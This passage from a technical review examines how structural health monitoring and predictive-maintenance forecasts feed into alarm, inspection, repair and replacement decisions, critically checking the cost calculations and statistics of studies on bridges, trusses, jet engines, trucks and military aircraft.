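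The fatigue calculation is also inconsistent. An appendix defines the probability that the crack has passed its critical depth by a given time, then uses it as the probability of failure within each interval, which counts the same failures repeatedly. If that probability stayed at 0.6 per cent for a year, the true risk for the year would be 0.6 per cent, but treating it as the risk for each month would give about 7 per cent. The main text describes a correct version, which removes failed cases after each step, so the size of the error depends on which version the software used.

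### The Chinese stay cable

The second case is a stay cable, SJS11. Its bridge appears, from the dimensions, to be the same one that Chen and colleagues studied. Li and colleagues decided each month whether to warn, looking a year ahead. Their method first warned at the 53rd decision, and inspectors found broken wires in the cable in the sixth year. For a neighbouring cable, SJS12, the method predicted no high risk within the following 60 months.

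The warning came between 8 and 19 months before the inspectors' discovery, depending on when in the sixth year they made it. This is more impressive than the Swedish result, because the method forecast the data instead of using later recordings. The wires may have broken before the inspectors found the damage, but Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Condition Assessment of Stay Cables through Enhanced Time Series Classification*, state that all 14 cables in a public dataset from the bridge were intact before 2011. If the months are counted from the first public recordings, in May 2006, the warning in month 53 came in September 2010.

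However, the test compares only one damaged cable with one sound one, so a method that picked between them at random would be right half the time. The test also provides almost no evidence about the false-alarm rate among sound cables, because when only one is tested and it causes no false alarm, the 95 per cent upper bound on that rate is 95 per cent. With ten sound cables and no false alarms, the bound would still have been 26 per cent.

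Testing more sound cables matters because a sound cable can look as abnormal as a damaged one. Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise each cable from its force record. On the 2011 data, it recognised the damaged cable, SJS11, only 28 per cent of the time, and a sound cable, SJX10, only 25 per cent of the time. They needed a second analysis, based on the ratio of forces within each pair of cables, to identify the damaged one.

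A simple fixed threshold can also pick out the right cable. Deng and colleagues trained a network to predict the tension in all 14 cables even when some sensors were missing, and applied a three-sigma limit to its errors. On 1 November 2011, only SJS11 crossed the limit. This was after the damage, so it was not an early warning, but the new method should still have to outperform this kind of baseline. The public data cover only ten days, with none between May 2009 and November 2011, so outsiders cannot use them to check the warning at month 53.

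The prices are another reason for doubt. With them, closing this bridge for a year would cost about €468 million and a collapse about €730 million, because 40,000 vehicles a day would have to take the detour. In a single choice between closing the bridge and leaving it open, closure would be worthwhile only if the chance of collapse exceeded 64 per cent. Rebuilding and deaths come to only €263 million, although Li and colleagues say that failure typically costs far more than disruption. Few owners would close such a bridge for a year because of one suspect cable without inspecting it first, but the method leaves out inspection.

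### What the proof guarantees

Li and colleagues also prove that updating the threshold never has a higher expected cost than keeping any fixed one. The proof works backwards from the last decision. At each decision the method can keep the old threshold, so it changes the threshold only when the model predicts that doing so will not raise the cost.

The proof of this result assumes that the models of crack growth, future data and costs are correct and stay the same, that the belief about the crack is updated exactly by Bayes' theorem, and that the expected costs contain no simulation error. If a gauge drifts and understates the stress, the software will recalculate the threshold from a wrong estimate of the crack, and a fixed threshold may then do better. The guarantee also applies only to comparisons with fixed thresholds on the same predicted risk, not to comparisons with control charts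 or with the alarm that detected the crack at Vänersborg.

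## Choosing maintenance from an uncertain forecast

An owner who receives a warning can keep the structure in service, inspect it, restrict its use, repair it or replace it. The cheapest choice, like the alarm threshold, depends on the probability of damage and on costs.

Suppose a large crack in a bridge member has a 5 per cent chance of bringing the bridge down within a month, and a collapse costs €10 million. Restricting the bridge to light trains costs €5,000 a month and cuts that chance to 1 per cent. An immediate inspection costs €4,000 and always reveals the crack, and a repair costs €60,000. If p is the probability that the crack exists, the expected costs over the month, in thousands of euros, are:

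| Action | Expected cost | p = 0.5% | p = 2% | p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 500p | 2.5 | 10 | 475 |
| Restrict traffic | 5 + 100p | 5.5 | 7 | 100 |
| Inspect, and repair any crack | 4 + 60p | 4.3 | 5.2 | 61 |
| Repair at once | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The owner should do nothing if the probability is below 0.9 per cent, send inspectors if it is between 0.9 and 93 per cent, and order the repair without an inspection if it is higher. Restricting traffic is never the cheapest option here. If the inspectors cannot come for a month, however, it is the cheapest option when the probability is between 1.25 and 55 per cent.

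The table covers only the next month. An unrepaired crack will still be there after that and will probably be longer, so the owner also needs a forecast of how damage will develop after each action. *A digital twin framework for civil engineering structures* (2023) and *Adaptive digital twins for predictive decision-making* (2025) include such forecasts for a railway bridge. A digital twin is a computer model that engineers keep up to date with sensor data. In both papers, the options include doing nothing, repairing the bridge, and admitting only trains that carry less than 18 tons per axle. In the 2025 model, the restriction makes new damage less likely and slows its growth, but only a repair removes existing damage.

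### From strain readings to a maintenance decision

Hughes, Barthorpe and colleagues (2021), in *A probabilistic risk-based decision framework for structural health monitoring*, set out a general method for such choices, which borrows from risk assessment in the nuclear and aerospace industries. It has four parts:

1. A classifier converts sensor data into a probability for each possible state of the structure.
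2. A fault tree specifies which combinations of broken parts make the structure fail.
3. A transition model gives the probability of each future state, given the present state and the chosen action.
4. A table of utilities assigns positive numbers to gains and negative numbers to losses.

Software then calculates the expected utility of each sequence of actions and picks the highest.

The example is a metre-long aluminium truss with four bays, each with two removable cross-members. A bay fails if it loses both cross-members, and the truss fails if any bay does. The truss earns 15 in each time step while it stands and loses 285 in each step when it has failed. Maintenance costs 100 and restores the truss to its undamaged state.

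Let q be the probability that the truss will have failed by the next step. Doing nothing is worth 15(1 − q) − 285q, or 15 − 300q. Maintenance is worth 15 − 100 = −85, ignoring the small chance of new damage. Over one step, maintenance is therefore better than doing nothing if q is above one third.

Looking two steps ahead can change the decision. Suppose the classifier gives a 50 per cent chance that one cross-member is missing, and the transition model gives the other cross-member in that bay a 30 per cent chance of failing in each step. The probability that the truss has failed is 15 per cent after one step and 25.5 per cent after two. Neither probability reaches a third, but maintaining now is worth −70, compared with −91.5 for doing nothing throughout. Waiting one step and then maintaining is worth −115, because the owner pays the same 100 after taking an extra risk.

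To test the method, Hughes and colleagues removed one cross-member at a time from a real truss, hung weights on the truss and recorded 192 sets of strains. They added 192 sets from a computer simulation of the undamaged truss. The software made two successive decisions for each set, 768 in all. Of these, 716 (93 per cent) matched the decision it would have made if it had known the true state of the truss. It ordered needless maintenance 40 times and failed to order worthwhile maintenance 12 times.

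The 93 per cent figure overstates how well the method performed, because it includes the second decisions, for which the right choice was always to do nothing. With these costs, any maintenance worth doing was worth doing at the first step. All 52 errors were in the first decisions, of which 86 per cent were right. The undamaged data also came from the same computer model that Hughes and colleagues used to train the damage detector, so the test provides little evidence about needless maintenance on a real, undamaged truss.

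The decisions were still much better than the classifier's estimates of where the damage was. Its neural network identified the missing cross-member only 60 per cent of the time. This was partly because in 72 of the 192 cases the missing member did not lie between the weight and the support, so its absence hardly changed the strains. Mistaking one missing member for another does no harm if both call for maintenance. When Hughes and colleagues raised the cost of failure to 450 or more, the loss of any cross-member called for maintenance. A designer should therefore concentrate on distinguishing damage that requires different actions.

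The transition model may be the hardest part to check on a real structure. Hughes and colleagues derived theirs by simulating loads, and set the maximum at about 6,900 kg so that an undamaged truss had a 0.5 per cent chance of damage in each step. Owners rarely have records to compare with such a model, because they usually repair damage before anyone can see how it would have developed.

### From remaining life to a replacement date

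For parts that wear out, engineers often forecast the remaining useful life (RUL), which is the time or number of cycles left before a part fails or must be withdrawn. Kamariotis, Tatsis and colleagues (2023), in *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance*, compare several ways of choosing a replacement date from such a forecast. The simplest is to replace the part now if

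chance of failure before the next opportunity ≥ cost of planned replacement / cost of replacement after failure.

Suppose a planned replacement costs €10,000, a replacement after failure costs €50,000, and the airline has a chance to replace the part every 10 flights. The break-even formula from earlier, F / (F + M), gives a threshold of 20 per cent, with F at €10,000 and M at €40,000. If the forecast follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 flights, a part expected to last 20 more flights has a 16 per cent chance of failing within 10, so the airline keeps it in service. A part expected to last 15 more flights has a 31 per cent chance, so the airline replaces it.

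This rule triggers maintenance too late because, as with the bridge closure earlier, waiting only postpones the cost, here by 10 flights. If parts last about 200 flights, each flight uses up about €50 of the part's value, so 10 more flights are worth about €500. Waiting also risks an extra €40,000 if the part fails. The break-even chance of failure is therefore about 500 / 40,000, or 1.25 per cent.

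Kamariotis and colleagues propose a replacement rule that assigns a cost in a similar way to the useful life lost by replacing a component early. In their simulations, the best threshold was below the simple ratio for every value of the ratio they tried.

A more cautious rule uses a low quantile of the forecast instead of its average. The 10th percentile is the remaining life that a part has a 90 per cent chance of exceeding. The table shows the expected remaining life at which each rule would replace the part:

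| Replace when | Standard deviation of 4 flights | Standard deviation of 10 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Expected life is 10 flights or less | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Chance of failure within 10 flights is at least 20% | 13.4 | 18.4 |
| 10th percentile is 10 flights or less | 15.1 | 22.8 |
| Chance of failure within 10 flights is at least 1.25% | 19.0 | 32.4 |

The 10th percentile lies 1.28 standard deviations below the average, so it falls to 10 flights before the average does. A less certain forecast therefore leads to earlier replacement.

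The quantile rule is equivalent to a probability threshold. If the 10th percentile is 10 flights, the chance of failure within 10 flights is 10 per cent. The right threshold depends on prices, and here a 10 per cent threshold is not cautious enough because the break-even probability is 1.25 per cent.

The last row also shows that reducing the forecast's standard deviation from 10 to 4 flights lets the airline use each part for about 13 more flights, worth about €670.

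If a spare takes time to arrive, the airline has to decide earlier. If delivery takes 20 flights and the part can be replaced only every 10 flights, the decision to order should depend on the chance of failure within the next 30 flights. Kamariotis and colleagues include the cost of storing a spare that arrives too early and the cost of leaving a machine idle when the spare arrives too late.

They judge a forecast by how much more maintenance costs per cycle than it would with perfect foresight. In the example, maintenance with perfect foresight costs about €50 a flight. Suppose that with a real forecast the airline gets an average of 180 flights from each part, and 5 per cent of parts fail before they are replaced. The average cost is €12,000 per part, or €67 a flight, which is a third more than with perfect foresight. This measure is more useful to an owner than the average forecasting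 error, because an error of 20 flights hardly matters for a new part but can be disastrous for a worn one.

Kamariotis and colleagues tested the rules on 2,000 simulated parts with an average life of 225 cycles. Rules that used the whole forecast distribution usually cost less than the simple ratio, but the simple rule with its threshold tuned to the data was the cheapest. However, they tuned and tested that threshold on the same 2,000 parts. An owner with records of only 20 failures could not tune it nearly as well.

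### When caution costs more than it saves

In *Transformer-Based Predictive Maintenance for Risk-Aware Instrument Calibration*, Parthasarathy, Kirubakaran and colleagues (2026) compared a point forecast with a cautious quantile for instruments that drift and need recalibrating. Because public data on repeated calibrations are scarce, they adapted C-MAPSS, NASA's set of simulated jet-engine lives. They treated some engine sensors as drifting instruments, set limits on the readings and inserted artificial resets to represent calibrations. Each calibration cost 1, and each violation, when a reading passed its limit, cost 5.

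They compared four rules. The reactive rule calibrates only after a violation, and the fixed rule calibrates at regular intervals. The other two calibrate when the forecast time to the next violation falls below a margin, using either a single best estimate or the 10th percentile. Each cell gives calibrations, violations and total cost:

| Dataset | Reactive | Fixed | Point forecast | 10th percentile |
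|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 289 / 289 / 1,734 | 417 / 289 / 1,862 | 743 / 90 / 1,193 | 2,386 / 26 / 2,516 |
| FD002 | 3,902 / 3,902 / 23,412 | 1,043 / 3,902 / 20,553 | 6,063 / 2,047 / 16,298 | 28,341 / 152 / 29,101 |
| FD003 | 4,805 / 4,805 / 28,830 | 503 / 4,805 / 24,528 | 9,075 / 13 / 9,140 | 9,284 / 11 / 9,339 |
| FD004 | 3,451 / 3,451 / 20,706 | 1,317 / 3,451 / 18,572 | 3,965 / 2,296 / 15,445 | 18,021 / 823 / 22,136 |

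The point forecast was the cheapest rule on all four datasets. The cautious rule prevented more violations, but on every dataset except FD003 it cost more than waiting for violations to happen. On FD001 it prevented 64 more violations than the point forecast but needed 1,643 more calibrations, or about 26 for each extra violation prevented. It would therefore be cheaper there only if a violation cost more than about 26 times as much as a calibration.

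The corresponding ratios are about 12 for FD002, 105 for FD003 and 10 for FD004. These ratios support Parthasarathy and colleagues' argument that caution is most valuable where the point forecast is least reliable. FD002 and FD004, where the simulated engines fly under six operating conditions instead of one, have the least accurate point forecasts and the lowest ratios. At the assumed ratio of 5, caution is still not worthwhile on either dataset.

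The two forecasts come from different neural networks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of caution. The network that produced the 10th percentile also produced a median, and a rule based on that median would have been a fairer comparison.

The cost calculation may also be wrong. The fixed schedule has exactly as many violations as the reactive rule on every dataset, although hundreds of regular calibrations should have prevented at least a few. The evaluation may not have reset an instrument's drift after each scheduled calibration. If so, it probably overstates the cost of the cautious rule, since in practice one early calibration would make the next several unnecessary.

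### One missed engine in 25

*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (Sharma, 2025) used the same simulated engines for their original purpose, forecasting engine failure. Its neural network gives an average and a variance for each engine's remaining life. Sharma counted an engine as needing maintenance if it had 30 cycles or fewer left, and compared the forecasts with the true values for the 100 test engines in FD001. The forecasts correctly flagged 24 of the 25 engines that needed maintenance and raised 3 false alarms among the other 75.

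These are good results from a small test. One miss in 25 is compatible with a true miss rate of about 0.1 to 20 per cent, and three false alarms in 75 are compatible with a PFA of about 0.8 to 11 per cent. Sharma also judged 30 cycles the best limit after comparing several on the same 100 engines, which may make the results look slightly too good.

A quarter of the test engines were close to failure, so 24 of the 27 alarms were right. If only 1 per cent of an airline's engines were that close, fewer than one alarm in five would be right at the same error rates.

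Counting errors on either side of a threshold also doesn't show how large they are. Forecasting 31 cycles for an engine with 29 left counts as a miss, but it does no harm if the airline checks again after 10 cycles. Forecasting 80 cycles for the same engine could be fatal. The largest overestimate among the 100 engines was 50.3 cycles, though Sharma does not report how much life that engine had left. Errors were smaller near failure, typically about 5 cycles for engines with 30 or fewer left.

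A replacement rule based on probability also needs the stated spread to be right. Sharma reports that the 95 per cent intervals contained the true value 93.5 to 95.2 per cent of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the average stated standard deviation of 8.4 cycles and average error of 12 cycles for FD001. If the errors followed bell curves of the stated width, the average error would be about 6.7 cycles. An airline should check this discrepancy before using the spread to decide how long an engine can stay in service.

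### A cost ratio of 50 to 1

*A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (Dhande, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared models on synthetic data for 10,000 computer-controlled machine tools. A missed failure costs $25,000, a false alarm $500 and a correct alarm $5,000. Catching a failure therefore saves $20,000, or 40 times the cost of a false alarm. The alarm threshold depends on this ratio rather than the 50 to 1 ratio the paper reports. The break-even probability of failure is 2.4 per cent.

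Each test covered 2,000 machines, of which 66 failed. The table gives averages over five tests, with savings relative to repairing machines only after they fail. The last two rows follow from the same prices:

| Rule | Failures missed | False alarms | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, balanced classes | 15 | 333 | 51.7% |
| Logistic regression, threshold tuned to costs | 11 | 502 | 50.7% |
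| Random forest, threshold tuned to costs | 2 | 207 | 70.8% |
| Bayesian causal model | 6 | 193 | 66.4% |
| Alarm on every machine | 0 | 1,934 | 21% |
| Perfect forecast | 0 | 0 | 80% |

The random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, saved nearly nine-tenths as much as a perfect forecast would have. More than three-quarters of its alarms were false, which is reasonable when a false alarm costs little.

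In the one direct comparison by Dhande and colleagues, the logistic regression tuned to costs saved slightly less than the untuned one. This does not support their conclusion that such tuning greatly improves the results. The untuned model already treated the two classes as equally common, so its 50 per cent threshold corresponds to a true failure probability of about 3.3 per cent. There was little to gain from tuning because this is close to the break-even of 2.4 per cent. The larger savings came from models that could represent combinations of conditions, such as a low speed together with a small temperature difference.

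The causal model saved less than the random forest but identified the likely cause of each failure, which helps a maintenance team choose the right repair. In one test, it detected all 62 heat, power and overstrain failures and named the correct cause every time. It detected only three of the seven tool-wear failures and named the correct cause for one of them. The synthetic data follow fixed rules for heat, power and overstrain, and the researchers built the relevant combinations of conditions into the model. Engineers rarely have such a complete list of causes for real machines, so the model would probably do less well in a factory.

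### Combining age, use and condition

Maintenance planners often have a recommended interval in months, a limit on operating cycles and a forecast of remaining life, which may give different maintenance dates. *Optimization of Predictive Maintenance Schedules under Uncertainty* (Baranowski and Bauer, 2026) combines these three inputs by simulating many possible futures and choosing the schedule with the best results. The paper tests this method on five invented machines over 12 periods, with 800 simulated futures.

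One version of the optimised combined schedule minimises the average cost, and a second, risk-averse version minimises the average cost over the worst tenth of outcomes.

| Policy | Average cost | Average of the worst tenth | Average maintenance period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined, lowest average cost | 148.8 | 151.4 | 2.0 |
| Combined, averse to risk | 149.2 | 150.9 | 1.8 |
| Calendar only | 916.8 | 1,499.2 | 6.4 |
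| Remaining life only | 1,132.4 | 1,831.1 | 8.6 |
| Operating cycles only | 1,296.4 | 1,940.0 | 8.0 |

Combining the signals mattered far more than risk aversion, which only moved one machine's maintenance forward by one period. Because failure is so expensive, the schedule with the lowest average cost already avoids almost every failure, leaving little risk for a cautious planner to remove.

The gap between the combined and single-signal policies is harder to interpret. The combined policies minimise the simulated costs used to score them, whereas the single-signal policies follow preset rules. The remaining-life rule, for example, triggered maintenance at a probability of 60 per cent, which is very late if failure is expensive. A fair test would also have optimised the trigger for each single signal.

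Baranowski and Bauer acknowledge that their cost model favours early maintenance, because it stops counting a machine's costs once the machine is serviced. The combined policies service most machines in the first few periods. A rule that serviced every machine in period 2, ignoring the signals, might have done almost as well, but they did not test one.

### Trucks and military aircraft in service

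In a simulation, researchers know when every engine will fail, so they can test thousands of decisions and find the price at which one rule becomes cheaper than another. But they cannot learn from it whether real engines wear in the same way or how much an airline would save. The simulated engines in C-MAPSS run until they fail, whereas airlines already service theirs, so a 70 per cent saving over waiting for failures is little help in estimating the saving over an existing maintenance schedule. If researchers also assume the prices, the saving applies only to owners with similar prices and failure rates.

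Data from working vehicles are rarer. Kharazian, Lindgren and colleagues (2024), in *SCANIA Component X dataset*, published sensor and repair records for one unnamed engine component in a fleet of Scania trucks. Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X*, trained models on these records to sort trucks into five classes, from healthy to about to fail. A 2024 competition had set the prices, at 7 to 10 for flagging a healthy truck and 200 to 500 for missing a failing one. Of the 5,045 test trucks, 142 were in one of the four failing classes:

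| Rule | Failing trucks missed | Healthy trucks flagged | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag no truck | 142 | 0 | 56,100 |
| Flag every truck as about to fail | 0 | 4,903 | 49,671 |
| Selected model | 14 | 3,147 | 37,733 |

The model cost 24 per cent less than flagging every truck, but it flagged almost two-thirds of the healthy ones. Only about 4 per cent of its alarms were correct. Dimidov and colleagues acknowledge that so many false positives turn the policy into a kind of preventive maintenance.

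The costs partly explain this. Missing a failing truck costs about 40 times as much as flagging a healthy one, so flagging a truck is worthwhile if its probability of failing is above about 2.5 per cent. Since 2.8 per cent of the trucks are failing, even a truck of average risk is worth flagging. An earlier competition entry that Dimidov and colleagues list for comparison cost 49,671, the same as flagging every truck.

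The model was also poor at predicting when a truck would fail. It put 51 of the 60 trucks closest to failure in the right class, but only one of the 82 trucks in the three intermediate classes. A fleet manager could use it to decide which trucks to call in soon, but not to plan workshop visits far ahead. The test used real sensor data and repairs, but it was retrospective, so it does not show what would have happened if Scania's customers had acted on the forecasts.

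There is even less evidence from fleets that act on forecasts. Defense News' *Predictive maintenance works. Why isn't the military using it more?* (2022) describes an Apache helicopter whose sensors detected a fault in its nose gearbox, which might have failed within hours. An Army commander said the early detection may have saved two lives and the aircraft. This one success shows that such a system can work, but not how many faults it misses or how many sound gearboxes mechanics remove.

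The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, examined forecast-based maintenance across the armed services in *Military Readiness* (2022). It found that the services had begun pilot programmes but did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts. Officials gave examples of improvements, but their experience was limited, and the services generally lacked measures for evaluating the results.

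GAO recommended that each service set specific, quantifiable measures. By January 2026, it had recorded only the Navy as having done so. The Navy now tracks scheduled and unscheduled maintenance hours per flight hour and the mean time between failures on selected weapon systems. Comparing these figures before and after a policy change, or between similar units with and without forecasts, could show whether the forecasts reduce unplanned work.

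## Judging whether monitoring is worth its cost

Monitoring a bridge can pay only by improving decisions, because sensors do not strengthen the bridge or lighten its traffic. Bolognani, Verzobio and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying the benefit of SHM*, point out that a manager with a limited budget might therefore ask why they should spend it on sensors instead of reinforcement. The value of information is the reduction in expected cost that comes from making better decisions with the data. A monitoring system is worth buying if that value exceeds the cost of installing and running it.

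The owner has to decide whether to pay for monitoring before there are any readings. The method for this is pre-posterior analysis, in which the analyst works out what the owner would do after each possible reading, what that would cost, and how likely the reading is.

### A decision tree for the threshold example

An analyst can draw the problem as a tree. The first branch is the choice of whether to buy sensors. Without sensors, the owner decides whether to respond and then finds out whether there was damage. With sensors, the owner sees a reading before deciding. The analyst works backwards from the tips of the tree, averaging costs over chance events and keeping the cheaper option at each choice.

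In the earlier threshold example, the best cut was a reading of 0.995. Every reading above it leads to the same action, so two branches are enough:

| Branch | Chance of reaching it | Cost of responding | Cost of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sensors | – | 10,400 | 10,500 |
| Sensors, reading above 0.995 | 16.7% | 12,020 | 53,060 |
| Sensors, reading below 0.995 | 83.3% | 10,080 | 1,980 |

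Without sensors, the owner should respond every time, at a cost of 10,400. With sensors, the owner should respond only to high readings. The average cost is then 16.7 per cent of 12,020 plus 83.3 per cent of 1,980, or about 3,660, so the data are worth about 6,740 per decision. Perfect knowledge would reduce the cost to 500, so no sensor could be worth more than 9,900 per decision.

The value of monitoring depends on how the owner uses the readings. With a three-sigma alarm threshold, the expected cost is 8,930 and the sensors save only about 1,470 per decision. If the system costs 100,000 and supports 20 decisions, it has to save 5,000 per decision to cover its cost. It saves that much with the better threshold but not with the three-sigma one.

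Multiplying 6,740 by 365 would be wrong for a system that takes daily readings, because damage missed today may set off an alarm tomorrow, and consecutive readings contain some of the same information. The decision tree for a permanent system has to cover the whole series of decisions.

### Data that cannot change the action

Monitoring data are worth nothing, however accurate, if the owner would do the same thing whatever the reading. Suppose damage is present in only 0.01 per cent of decisions, and a detector has a probability of detection (POD) of 50 per cent and a probability of false alarm (PFA) of 1 per cent, so it is right about 99 per cent of the time. An alarm raises the probability of damage to 0.5 per cent, which is still below the break-even probability of 0.99 per cent. The owner should therefore do nothing even when the alarm sounds, and the detector has no value for this decision.

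Information is worth most when the choice without it is close. The next table changes one assumption of the threshold example at a time and resets the cut to its cheapest value:

| Assumption | Value of perfect knowledge | Value of the sensors |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 9,900 | 6,740 |
| Damage ten times rarer | 1,000 | 280 |
| Damage ten times more common | 9,000 | 2,400 |
| Extra cost of a miss ten times lower | 1,000 | 280 |
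| Extra cost of a miss ten times higher | 9,900 | 2,780 |

The owner can usually leave the structure alone if damage is rare or inexpensive, and few readings are strong enough to change that decision. If damage is common or very expensive, the owner should act unless a reading is very reassuring.

Del Pozo, Svendsen and Øiseth (2023), in *Implementation of Decision Analysis on a Structural Health Monitoring System*, varied the cost ratio in this way for a steel bridge whose vibrations had been measured in both undamaged and damaged states. They used the results of a damage classifier to update the probabilities in a decision tree, then repeated the calculation with subsets of the sensors to see how expected costs depended on the size of the network. Such calculations often take the probability of detection from a simulation, a weakness this study avoids by using measurements from the damaged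 bridge.

### Fifty years of a simulated bridge

Kamariotis, Chatzi and Straub (2021), in *Value of information from vibration-based structural health monitoring*, carried out the analysis for the whole life of a two-span bridge. In one case the river gradually washes away the ground under the middle pier (scour), and in the other the middle of each span corrodes. They simulated the bridge as follows:

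1. Draw a possible 50-year history of deterioration at random.
2. For each year, simulate noisy readings from accelerometers and extract the bridge's natural frequencies and, for corrosion, the shapes in which it vibrates.
3. Use Bayes' theorem to update the estimated deterioration, and from it the failure rate, which is the chance that a bridge still standing will fail in the coming year.
4. Repair the bridge if that rate exceeds a threshold, and add up the costs, discounted at 2 per cent a year.

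They ran 1,000 histories for scour and 2,000 for corrosion, and chose the threshold with the lowest average cost. Without monitoring, the owner has only the initial deterioration model, so the repair comes in the same year in every history or not at all. A failure costs €10 million. The table gives expected lifetime costs and values in euros:

| Damage | Cost of repair | Cost without monitoring | Cost with monitoring | Value of monitoring | Value of knowing the condition exactly |
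|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scour | 1,000,000 | 45,395 | 12,552 | 32,843 | 35,013 |
| Scour | 100,000 | 45,395 | 3,125 | 42,270 | 42,717 |
| Scour | 10,000 | 5,924 | 1,109 | 4,815 | 4,918 |
| Corrosion | 1,000,000 | 26,792 | 26,792 | 0 | 132 |
| Corrosion | 100,000 | 26,792 | 25,334 | 1,458 | 2,871 |
| Corrosion | 10,000 | 9,308 | 9,200 | 108 | 497 |

How monitoring saves money depends on the cost of a scour repair. When a repair costs €100,000, an owner without data never repairs, and monitoring saves money by preventing failures. When it costs €10,000, that owner repairs every bridge in year 31. After discounting, the repair accounts for about €5,400 of the €5,924, so monitoring saves money mainly by avoiding repairs to bridges that don't need them.

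The result for corrosion is zero because the monitoring data never changed the action. Repairing corrosion costs €1 million, and the data did not make a repair worthwhile in any of the 2,000 histories.

The largest value in the table is €42,270, so twelve accelerometers and 50 years of data collection would have to cost less than that for monitoring to be worthwhile. Kamariotis and colleagues acknowledge that the values look small and note that they allowed only one repair in the bridge's life. They recommend calculating the value of exact knowledge first, because it is much easier to compute. If the monitoring system costs more than that value, there is no need to simulate sensor data.

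The estimates are also uncertain. In the first two scour cases, the standard error is about a third of the value, because monitoring changed the repair date in only a few of the histories. For scour, monitoring captures 94 to 99 per cent of the value of exact knowledge. That is probably too high for a real bridge, because the same structural model was used to generate and interpret the data, and the simulation left out temperature, which also shifts natural frequencies.

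### How many sensors to buy

The same method can estimate what extra sensors are worth. For corrosion with a repair cost of €35,000, Kamariotis and colleagues found that monitoring was worth €4,614 with 24 accelerometers and €2,711 with 12. The additional 12 are therefore worth about €1,900, or €160 each, and would be worth adding only if each cost less than that to buy, install and maintain for 50 years.

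*Determination of structural and damage detection system influencing parameters* (Long, Döhler and Thöns, 2020) describes a case in which extra sensors reduced the net value of monitoring. The simulated structure is a truss girder with 29 members and a service life of 50 years, and the whole girder fails if any member fails. The owner can monitor it for one year and repairs it if the estimated probability of failure exceeds 1 in 10,000. Building the girder costs 100 units, a failure costs 1,000 and each sensor costs 0.1.

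The value of monitoring, minus the cost of the sensors, rose from one sensor to three and fell with five and eight. Eight sensors were more likely to detect damage than three, but the improvement was worth less than the extra sensors cost. At these costs, a sensor has to prevent one failure in 10,000 girders to pay for itself. The best place for three sensors was beside the most heavily loaded members.

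The value also fell as the PFA rose from 0.1 to 1 and then 5 per cent. More false alarms led to more repairs over the girder's life, which raised the total cost even though each repair was cheaper because the damage was at an early stage. Long and colleagues conclude that the PFA should be as small as possible, but the three-sigma cut in the threshold example shows that this cannot be a general rule. False alarms are expensive in this study because they trigger repairs rather than cheap inspections.

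Their cost formula may also overstate the risk that monitoring can reduce. It adds up each year's probability of failure, so it probably counts some failures more than once, a problem described earlier for the Vänersborg calculation.

### Buying a single inspection

An inspection also provides information at a cost, so the same calculation can show whether to order one. In *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support*, Hughes, Bull and colleagues (2022) use risk-based active learning, which applies this calculation to every new reading. A classifier estimates the probability of each state of the structure, and software calculates how much it would be worth to know the true state before choosing between repair and doing nothing. If that value exceeds the cost of an inspection, an engineer inspects the structure, and the classifier learns from the result.

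In their first example, the structure earns 10 in each time step if it is sound or slightly damaged and 5 if it is significantly damaged, and loses 75 if it has failed. A repair costs 30 and an inspection 7. With their probabilities for how damage develops, the value of an inspection works out as follows:

| What the classifier reports | Value of inspecting | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| 50% sound, 50% slight damage | 0 | Do nothing |
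| 90% significant damage, 10% failed | 5.4 | Do nothing |
| 80% significant damage, 20% failed | 7.2 | Inspect |
| 60% significant damage, 40% failed | 5.4 | Repair without inspecting |
| 80% sound, 20% failed | 10.8 | Inspect |

An inspection is worth nothing in the first row, where the classifier is most uncertain, because the owner would leave the structure alone in either state. The third and last rows have the same chance of failure, but an inspection is worth more in the last row because repairing a sound structure wastes more than repairing a significantly damaged one.

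Hughes and colleagues also tested the rule on 3,932 sets of natural frequencies from the Z24 bridge, setting the cost of an inspection at 30, maintenance at 100 and advanced damage at 1,000. Over 1,000 repetitions, inspections chosen by value improved decisions faster than inspections chosen at random, but the later inspections chosen by value made decisions slightly worse. The rule selects mainly borderline cases for inspection, so the classifier is trained on an unrepresentative sample. In the first example, significant damage eventually made up about 80 per cent of inspected cases but only about a quarter of all cases.

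A different type of classifier largely solved this problem. It learns only the boundaries between states, whereas the original learns what readings from each state typically look like. On the Z24 data, it led to better decisions with fewer inspections, and the decisions did not get worse later. It identified the bridge's state less accurately than the original, because it had hardly any confirmed cases of advanced damage to learn from and confused advanced damage with early damage. Both call for maintenance, so this confusion did not make the decisions worse.

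The rule has two weaknesses. First, it counts only the benefit to the current decision. Inspection results also improve later decisions, so the rule probably orders too few inspections at the start. Second, a skipped inspection cannot be made up later. *Active learning for regression in engineering populations* (2024), which extends the rule from classes to continuous quantities, notes that an owner who decides against an inspection loses access to the information it would have provided.

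The second weakness is more dangerous, because the software calculates the value of an inspection from the classifier's own probabilities. Suppose the true probabilities are those in the third row of the table, but the classifier puts the chance of failure at 2 per cent instead of 20. The software then values an inspection at 1.1 instead of 7.2 and does not order one. Hughes and colleagues found that their original classifier was overconfident about readings unlike those in its training data, and an inspection is often most useful after such readings.

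### Assumed deterioration and assumed costs

A pre-posterior analysis needs a model of how the structure will deteriorate before there are any data to check that model against. Kamariotis, Chatzi and colleagues (2024) write in *Monitoring-Supported Value Generation for Managing Structures and Infrastructure Systems* that adequate models exist for only a small subset of the ways structures deteriorate, that the costs are uncertain, and that estimates of the value of monitoring often vary widely.

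The value of monitoring the two-span bridge depends on the damage model. The scour model gives a 10 per cent chance that the pier's support will lose more than nine-tenths of its stiffness within 50 years. The corrosion model gives a 1 per cent chance of an equally severe loss at each damaged spot. With a repair cost of €1 million, monitoring is worth €32,843 under the scour model and nothing under the corrosion model. The type of damage also differs, but an owner who was unsure whether the chance of severe damage was 1 or 10 per cent could not rely on either figure.

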